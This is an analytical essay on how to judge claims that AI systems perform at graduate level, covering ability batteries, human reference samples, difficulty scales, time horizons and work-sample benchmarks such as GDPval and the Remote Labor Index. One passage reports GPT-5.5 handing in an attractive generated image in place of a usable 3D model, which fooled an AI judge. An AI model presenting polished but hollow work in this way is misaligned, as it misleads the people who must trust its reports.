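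A strength can also compensate for a weakness. Developers give a model with no long-term storage a very large working memory, or let it search its old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The workarounds matter if the claim is that the system has a graduate's memory, although people also use workarounds, such as diaries and captions. An employer may not care how the system remembered a client's instructions as long as it did.

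Changing the weights does not stop high scores in other domains from making up for a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat a lack of memory as no worse than slowness. He proposes illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability is related to the general factor in people. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Long-term storage, which he considers indispensable for building on experience, gets only 7%. With these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 64%, even though it scored zero on long-term storage. Reynolds describes the weights as a starting point and wants evaluators to report both the equal-weight and reweighted totals. But under any weights, a zero in one domain can lower the total by no more than that domain's weight, so an indispensable ability needs a required minimum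 score.

Reynolds also objects that one test on one day cannot distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. He suggests retesting a system after a delay or without its usual aids, and correlating its ten scores before and after. The correlation measures whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses has stayed the same, but not whether the scores have risen or fallen overall. If all ten scores fell by half, the correlation would still be 1, so evaluators would also need to report the size of the fall.

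In a later paper, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues more generally that anyone who reports a score must keep the detail that later claims will need. A reader who sees only the .70 cannot tell whether it came from system A or system C. If AI models are specialising, as Krakauer argues from a very small sample, a single total would also become less informative.

### Percentiles on ten faculties

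Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives no total score. Its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The last two combine several of the others. The list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' list but has no separate domain for mathematics, or for reading and writing. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, though the paper recommends recording response times on every task.

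The tasks should be private, independently audited and varied in format. If each faculty is tested with both multiple-choice and open tasks, researchers can use the check Campbell and Fiske proposed to find out whether scores reflect the faculty or the format. The paper also considers tools more carefully than most. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers, so evaluators must decide which tools to allow for each task.

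The human reference is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The paper proposes this group as a compromise that covers a wide range of people but excludes those without the knowledge that formal education usually develops. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

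This is a lower standard than "graduate", since many people in the sample would have no degree. If graduates scored half a standard deviation above the sample as a whole, with the same spread, a system at the sample's median would be at the 31st percentile of graduates. Researchers could publish graduates' results separately if they tested enough of them.

A profile of percentiles can mislead in the other direction. According to the paper, a system that scores below the median on even one of the ten faculties shows significant cognitive weaknesses, while one that scores above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. But few people are above the median on all ten. Suppose scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates .5, about as closely as ability tests do in people. Each score then behaves like the sum of a shared part, g, and a separate part, e,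 with equal spread. A person is above the median on all ten only if −g is smaller than every one of the ten e's. Since −g and the e's are eleven independent quantities with the same distribution, this is true of one person in eleven.

On these assumptions, only 9% of people would be above the median on all ten faculties, and the other 91% would have what the paper calls a significant weakness. The rule is still a sensible way to find gaps in an AI system, but it is too strict as a definition of matching a typical educated adult, because typical educated adults would not meet it.

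The paper, published in March 2026, presents a plan without results. Its three example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind was still developing private tasks with academic researchers. The paper criticises earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Its own design would provide such comparisons once researchers had tested a suitable sample of people. They would still have to show that the tasks measure the same faculties in people and AI systems, and the paper lists construct validity as a source of uncertainty.

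### Scales anchored in difficulty

Designers can also describe levels of difficulty and ask which level a system reaches. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, do this with five levels in each of nine areas of human ability, including language and problem solving. Policymakers can easily understand these descriptions, but the descriptions alone do not show how many graduates would reach each level.

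ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), rates the demands of individual questions. A language model reads each question along with a set of written criteria, then rates it on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A physics problem might get a 3 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people. The ratings do not depend on who has answered the question, so evaluators can compare benchmarks that no person has taken.

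To connect such levels to people, Romero and colleagues, in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the formula:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer the question correctly, and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

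Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. One PISA question for 15-year-olds gives a formula for the length of a man's steps and asks how fast he is walking. In the PISA sample, 19% answered it correctly. The language model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the sample, then estimates what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly. It allows for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what people forget after leaving school. If its estimate were 8%, the question's level would rise from 0.7 to 1.1.

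To test the method, the researchers gave five language models results from one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample. The table compares the models' predictions with a baseline that uses the subgroup's results as the estimate. ICAR is a set of short reasoning tests, and TIMSS is an international study of mathematics and science in schools.

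| Test | Average error, subgroup's own results | Average error, language models | Correlation, subgroup's own results | Correlation, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 points | 3.0 to 4.3 points | .95 | .92 to .98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points | .83 | .53 to .71 |

The adjustment clearly reduced the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five models had larger errors with the adjustment than without it, and all five had lower correlations. This comparison is approximate because the unadjusted figures are averages over subgroups. The PISA results were in between, with errors of 8.7 to 11.2 points and correlations of .76 to .83.

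Romero and colleagues then sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well the method had worked. The correlation was about .59 in the better cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia, and about .02 in the other, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They take this as proof that the method fails predictably as a country's culture gets further from the models' training data. They may be right, but sorting countries by success will always produce a better and a worse cluster, and they explained the difference only afterwards. A fairer test would measure cultural distance first and then predict where the method would fail.

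Even good results on this test would leave the most important step unsupported. Reynolds (2026) points out that evidence for two separate inferences does not automatically support the chain that joins them. The researchers checked the inference from a subgroup to the sample it belongs to, but the scale depends on the inference from that sample to the world's population. Most people in ICAR's original sample were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States, so even a perfect prediction for that sample would reveal little about farmers in their sixties who left school at twelve.

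The language models' estimates for the world also differed from one another. On ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the sample's actual results by an average of 17 points and another's by 34, so the two sets of estimates must have differed from each other by an average of at least about 17 points. No data exist to show which set was closer to the world's actual results.

The estimates also suggest that levels on different scales are far from equivalent. Romero and colleagues calculate a base of about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, and about 1.6 for comprehension. Going up two levels would make success about 1,000 times rarer on the volume scale but only 2.6 times rarer on the comprehension scale. A system at level 3 on both would be exceptional by human standards in volume but ordinary in comprehension. Some of the fitted lines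 behind these bases match the data poorly, so the exact figures may change.

The method uses human performance to build a scale and then places people on it, which invites the objection that it is circular. Romero and colleagues reply that one could use the average human foot as a unit of length and still measure people's feet with it. This answers the objection well, since any unit needs some reference. But finding the average foot length would require measuring feet, whereas here a language model estimates the average.

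The more serious circularity is that language models rate the questions, estimate how people would do on them, and are then among the systems that the scale measures. If a model overestimates how hard people find a question because models find it hard, models that can answer it will look better than they are. Giving some of the questions to random samples of adults in a few very different countries would show how large such errors are.

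The world's population is also a low standard. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that it includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so an AI system may reach "human level" on this scale more easily than it would match healthy, educated adults. They suggest placing particular groups on the scale once it is fixed. Graduates could be one of those groups, but researchers would have to test graduates to find their position.

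### Human working time as a scale

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. It would complete 80% of 1-hour tasks and 33% of 8-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability should then use it only for tasks of up to 1 hour, despite its 4-hour horizon.

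Hours are easier to interpret than points on an index, and they are based on people doing the tasks. Romero and colleagues welcome this, but note that these people are a very specific group and that the measure does not cover a wide range of cognitive abilities. Hours measured on software engineers' work, for example, are a poor guide to historians' work.

The scale also has an upper limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has already reached at least that level. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in a set, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and distinguishing between them would require longer tasks. Such tasks are expensive to produce because a skilled person has to spend days on each one.

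A model's time horizon does not directly compare it with graduates, because a recent graduate may take much longer than an experienced worker on the same task, or may fail to complete it. A model with a 4-hour horizon completes 50% of the tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours. It would be behind graduates if they completed 60% of those tasks, and well ahead if they completed only 30%. To find out how graduates perform, researchers would need to give them the same tasks and record their failures as well as their times.

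## Whether scores predict the work graduates do

An employer who reads that a system is "at graduate level" usually wants to know how well it would do a graduate's job. Kane used the term "extrapolation" for the inference from performance on test questions to performance elsewhere, and this inference needs evidence from outside the test. For people, that evidence is mostly a correlation between test scores and later results. Researchers have collected little evidence of this kind for AI systems, and have instead tested them directly on pieces of professional work.

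### How well tests predict study and work in people

In 2001, the psychologists Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones combined studies of more than 80,000 students who had taken the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school. After statistical corrections, grades in graduate school correlated .34 with verbal scores, .32 with quantitative scores and .41 with scores on tests in the student's own subject. The correlations with research output were much lower, at .09 for verbal scores, .11 for quantitative scores and .21 for subject tests. The GRE therefore predicts grades better than research output, although research is closer to what most people mean by "PhD-level" work.

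For a long time, the usual estimate of the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance was about .5. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at .51 in an influential 1998 review. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues recalculated it as .31, mainly because they rejected a correction that earlier researchers had applied.

The correction deals with range restriction: employers, like universities, have results only for the people they selected, which tends to lower the correlation. If applicants' scores spread U times as widely as employees' scores, the usual correction is:

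corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Suppose a study of employees finds a correlation of .25, and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of .60. Correcting for the unreliable ratings raises the correlation to .32. If U is 1.5, correcting for range restriction as well raises it to .46.

Sackett and colleagues pointed out that most of the old studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually hired without using the test. The test could not have directly restricted the range of their scores, so they argued that a large correction was unjustified. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range may be restricted anyway, because employers choose people by their education and interviews, which are related to ability, and employees who cannot cope tend to leave. Settling this would require applicants' scores from the original studies, which researchers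 often do not have.

### What a correlation of .3 allows

If test scores and job performance are both in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is:

expected performance = r × test score

At r = .3, a person two standard deviations above average on the test is expected to be 0.6 standard deviations above average at work, but individuals vary widely. If both measures are normally distributed, about 26% of people with this test score will perform below average. At r = .5, the expected performance is 1.0 standard deviation above average and about 12% will perform below average, so the dispute over range restriction matters to anyone who hires by test score.

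The same rule may not hold for an AI system. Suppose a system scores 90 on a battery on which graduates average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. Its score is two standard deviations above the graduates' average, so the rule would put its work 0.6 standard deviations above their average, at the 73rd percentile of graduates.

A test score can predict job performance among people but not for a machine that lacks their other abilities. Suppose scores on an arithmetic test correlate .3 with performance among accountants. If a pocket calculator scored four standard deviations above their average, a prediction from that correlation would rank it above 88% of them as an accountant. The prediction works for accountants because nearly everyone who takes the test can also read an email, remember a client and notice that an invoice is missing. These abilities hardly affect the correlation because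 the accountants share them, but the prediction depends on them.

A language model has far more in common with an accountant than a calculator does, but the employer still needs to find out which of the unmeasured abilities the model has. A correlation estimated among people can't show that, so the model's work could be better than the rule predicts, or much worse.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

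OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known attempt to test systems on professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quotation in a spreadsheet, using a price list and standards that she must look up.

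For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, with both unlabelled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

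These experts had at least four years' experience (14 on average) and a record of promotion and professional recognition, so matching them is a higher standard than matching a new graduate. The comparison did not include new graduates, so how much higher is unknown. Suppose graduates' work would beat the experts' a quarter of the time, and that a single scale of quality determines the odds in every comparison, as in chess ratings. An expert then has odds of 3 to 1 against a graduate, and a model that beats the experts 74% of the time has odds of about 2.8 to 1 against an expert. Multiplying these gives the model odds of about 8.5 to 1 against a graduate, or about a 90% chance of producing the better work. Having a few dozen graduates do the tasks would replace the assumed rate with data. Some of the occupations, such as customer service, do not usually require a degree.

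Win rates also don't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 lost, and these experts rated about 29% of the failures as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, meaning mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 60% of its comparisons, about 17% of all its work was unfit for use and nearly 2% was dangerous or harmful. In another 23% of the ratings, the experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. The experts did not rate the professionals' work for severity, so the 2% cannot be compared with a human rate.

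The need to check for such mistakes reduces the value of a fast system. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average, while reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes. If an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not better than a professional's, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + (1 − .39) × 404 = 360 minutes

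Here 4.5 minutes is the model's working time and .39 is its win rate. The expert saves about 11% of the time the work would take unaided. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the same procedure would take longer than working unaided. If a later model succeeded 74% of the time and nothing else changed, the total time would fall to about 219 minutes.

The tasks are also better specified than most work. Each prompt contains the full context, and the model answers once, without asking questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. A new graduate often has to work out these details, so a high win rate on complete instructions may overstate how well a system would do in the same job.

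### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects come from past work bought from freelancers, and each includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's product as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of products that pass is the automation rate.

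At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best of six systems, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.8%. These rates amount to six and two of the 240 projects, so the order of the systems meant very little. Many of the failures were crude. Corrupted files appeared in 17.6% of the products, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisation.

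Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Newer versions of these models have since followed. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has 16.1% for Fable 5, presumably from an earlier count.) The leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 11% to 20%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by five projects, which could easily be chance.

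Some of the rise may come from the harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until the agent approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had better software and more time when it scored 3.75%, so better models probably account for much of the increase since then.

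An automation rate of 15.8% does not show that Fable 5 performs worse than graduates in general. The benchmark uses a professional's product as the standard for success on each project and does not include a second freelancer's attempt at the same brief, so it provides no human success rate to compare with Fable 5's. The projects also come from 23 categories of work. If they were spread evenly, a design graduate who could complete every project in her own category and none elsewhere would score 1/23, or 4.3%. Fable 5's score would be almost four times hers, but it might still be unable to do her job.

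### Whether a general score forecasts results at work

The two benchmarks can give very different impressions of similar systems. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but at a medium setting it completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A single scale of capability can fit both figures if it treats the projects as much harder. But to use such a scale, an employer would have to know how hard her own work is for models, and she may not be able to judge that from how long the work takes people. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take professionals under two hours, and their win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with human working time, and if anything rose slightly. METR's time horizon therefore fits this kind of work poorly.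 For example, a model may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding work that takes people hours.

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its index of general capability with their performance on its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather the context and use the tools that employees use. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In a later round with six models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

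This was a small test in which one organisation used its own tasks and standards, and a new graduate might not meet those standards in the first month either. It does show that a model can come first in a general ranking and still fall short at a particular workplace. Hong and colleagues suggest this can happen because benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and calibrate difficulty against earlier models rather than people, and because developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark.

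A study comparable to those of employees would correlate battery scores with results in the field across many models. Such studies seem to be rare, and the small number of models limits what they could show. The Remote Labor Index leaderboard has 15 entries, including three versions of Manus and two settings of GPT-5.2. If general capability correlated .50 with automation rate across 15 independent systems, the 95% interval would run from −.02 to .81. That range includes both no relationship and a stronger relationship than any ability test has with job performance in people. Differences in release date would also inflate the correlation, as they inflate correlations between benchmarks.

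### When members of the public use the model

A language model's score can fail to predict how well people do with its help, even when the test uses the same problems. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomised trial with colleagues in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

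| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, users often left out important symptoms and could not tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones, which may explain this result. Models working alone received the whole description at once.

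A medical exam also gives its candidates a tidy summary of the patient. The exam is still informative about medical graduates because medical schools also teach students to question patients, so graduates who have the knowledge it tests usually have that skill too. The trial gives a reason to doubt that this is true of these models. It had no group that consulted a doctor, so it does not show how far behind a graduate the models were. The participants were also imagining an illness, and newer models may be better at asking questions.

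Trials of this kind have weaknesses that benchmarks lack. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list several in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, such as control participants who secretly use AI and developers who update a model halfway through the study. Access to AI may also raise people's scores without improving their diagnoses if graders reward fluent, lengthy answers. And a result for untrained members of the public may not hold for nurses. Such a trial measures the effect of giving certain people access to a certain system. Hospitals often need to know this effect, but it differs from the system's own ability.

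### Work samples instead of abilities

For a well-defined task that an employer can sample at random, a direct trial is better evidence than any battery of ability tests. If she wants price quotations, for example, she can have the system prepare 100 of them and check the results. She needs no theory of ability.

Work samples are weaker evidence about a whole job. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of hiring methods found them among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of .54. Sackett and colleagues' revision lowered that to .33, barely above cognitive tests. The correlation is presumably this low partly because performance also depends on things a short sample leaves out, such as whether the employee keeps improving or gets on with clients.

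Designers can't sample at random from everything graduates do, so they choose tasks they can collect and grade. GDPval covers occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, according to GPT-4o's classification, and it leaves out work that requires proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork, contact with clients, and products that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser.

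APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its designers added irrelevant files to imitate a real office, but they also lowered scores by revising tasks to make them harder for models. In February 2026, the best results were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. None of these figures measures the share of graduate work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on all three rise, but they think even perfect scores would only mean that people delegate and check more work, because the benchmarks cover isolated tasks, not whole jobs.

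Grading is the other difficulty, because a report, unlike a multiple-choice question, has no single right answer, and professionals disagree about its quality. On GDPval, pairs of expert graders agreed 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement, but its grading may not be more reliable, because almost all the work failed and evaluators who reject almost everything will usually agree. If two evaluators each accepted 3% of products at random, they would agree .97² + .03² = 94.2% of the time. For their cost analysis, Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of wrongly accepted work by re-examining every product that evaluators had passed. They expected agreement to fall as systems improved.

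Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the pass rate for earlier models matched the 3.3% found by human graders, then used the judge to grade two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of .90), but it rated the newer ones two to three times as capable as they were. As in the regression problem, a rule fitted to one population gave wrong levels in the next. Such overestimates can happen when a product looks better than it is. For an architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator would discover this only by opening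 the 3D file in the right software, which AI judges still do unreliably.

### People and AI working together

Graduates who start work in 2026 will probably use AI, and AI systems in offices will usually work alongside people. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that evaluators should measure teams of people and AI systems. They argue that benchmarks that treat beating people as success encourage developers to build systems that replace people. They also argue that testing a system alone rewards confident final answers and neglects abilities that matter in use, such as asking a good question or admitting doubt.

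The separate scores of a graduate and an AI system do not determine how well they perform together. Suppose the graduate solves 60% of problems, the system solves 70%, and their mistakes are independent. If she always picks the right answer when only one of them has it, together they solve 1 − .4 × .3 = 88%. If she chooses at random in those cases, they solve 65%, less than the system alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which improving a system's own accuracy could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. Performance also depends on how the system helps. In a study of creative writing by Chen and Chan, feedback from a language model brought non-experts closer to expert quality, while having the model write the first draft made experts' work worse.

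The main objections to testing people and AI as a team are cost and noise. People differ in skill, motivation and how well they use AI, so a team's score may reflect the person more than the system. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and think measuring people's skill with AI is a good place to start. They would keep standalone tests for cheap screening, use simulated users while a system is in development, and reserve trials with real participants for systems close to release. The simulated users would also need validating, since current ones probably underrepresent people's fatigue, bias and variety.

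For an employer deciding whether to buy an AI system, results from graduates working with the system are more useful than a claim that it has a graduate's abilities. If a firm's graduates solve 60% of problems alone and 88% with the system, the firm has good reason to buy it, whether or not the system reasons as they do. But the 88% measures how graduates and the system perform together, so it cannot show that the system is at graduate level.

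The first study that Kulveit and colleagues propose would provide both kinds of evidence. It would compare four ways of fixing real faults in public software projects: developers working alone, developers working with an AI system in real time, an AI system working separately and handing its results to developers, and the AI system working alone. The researchers would measure how many faults were fixed in each condition, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the system's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. If the developers were a representative sample of recent computer science graduates, comparing the first and last conditions would show how the system's work compared with graduates' work on this kind of task.
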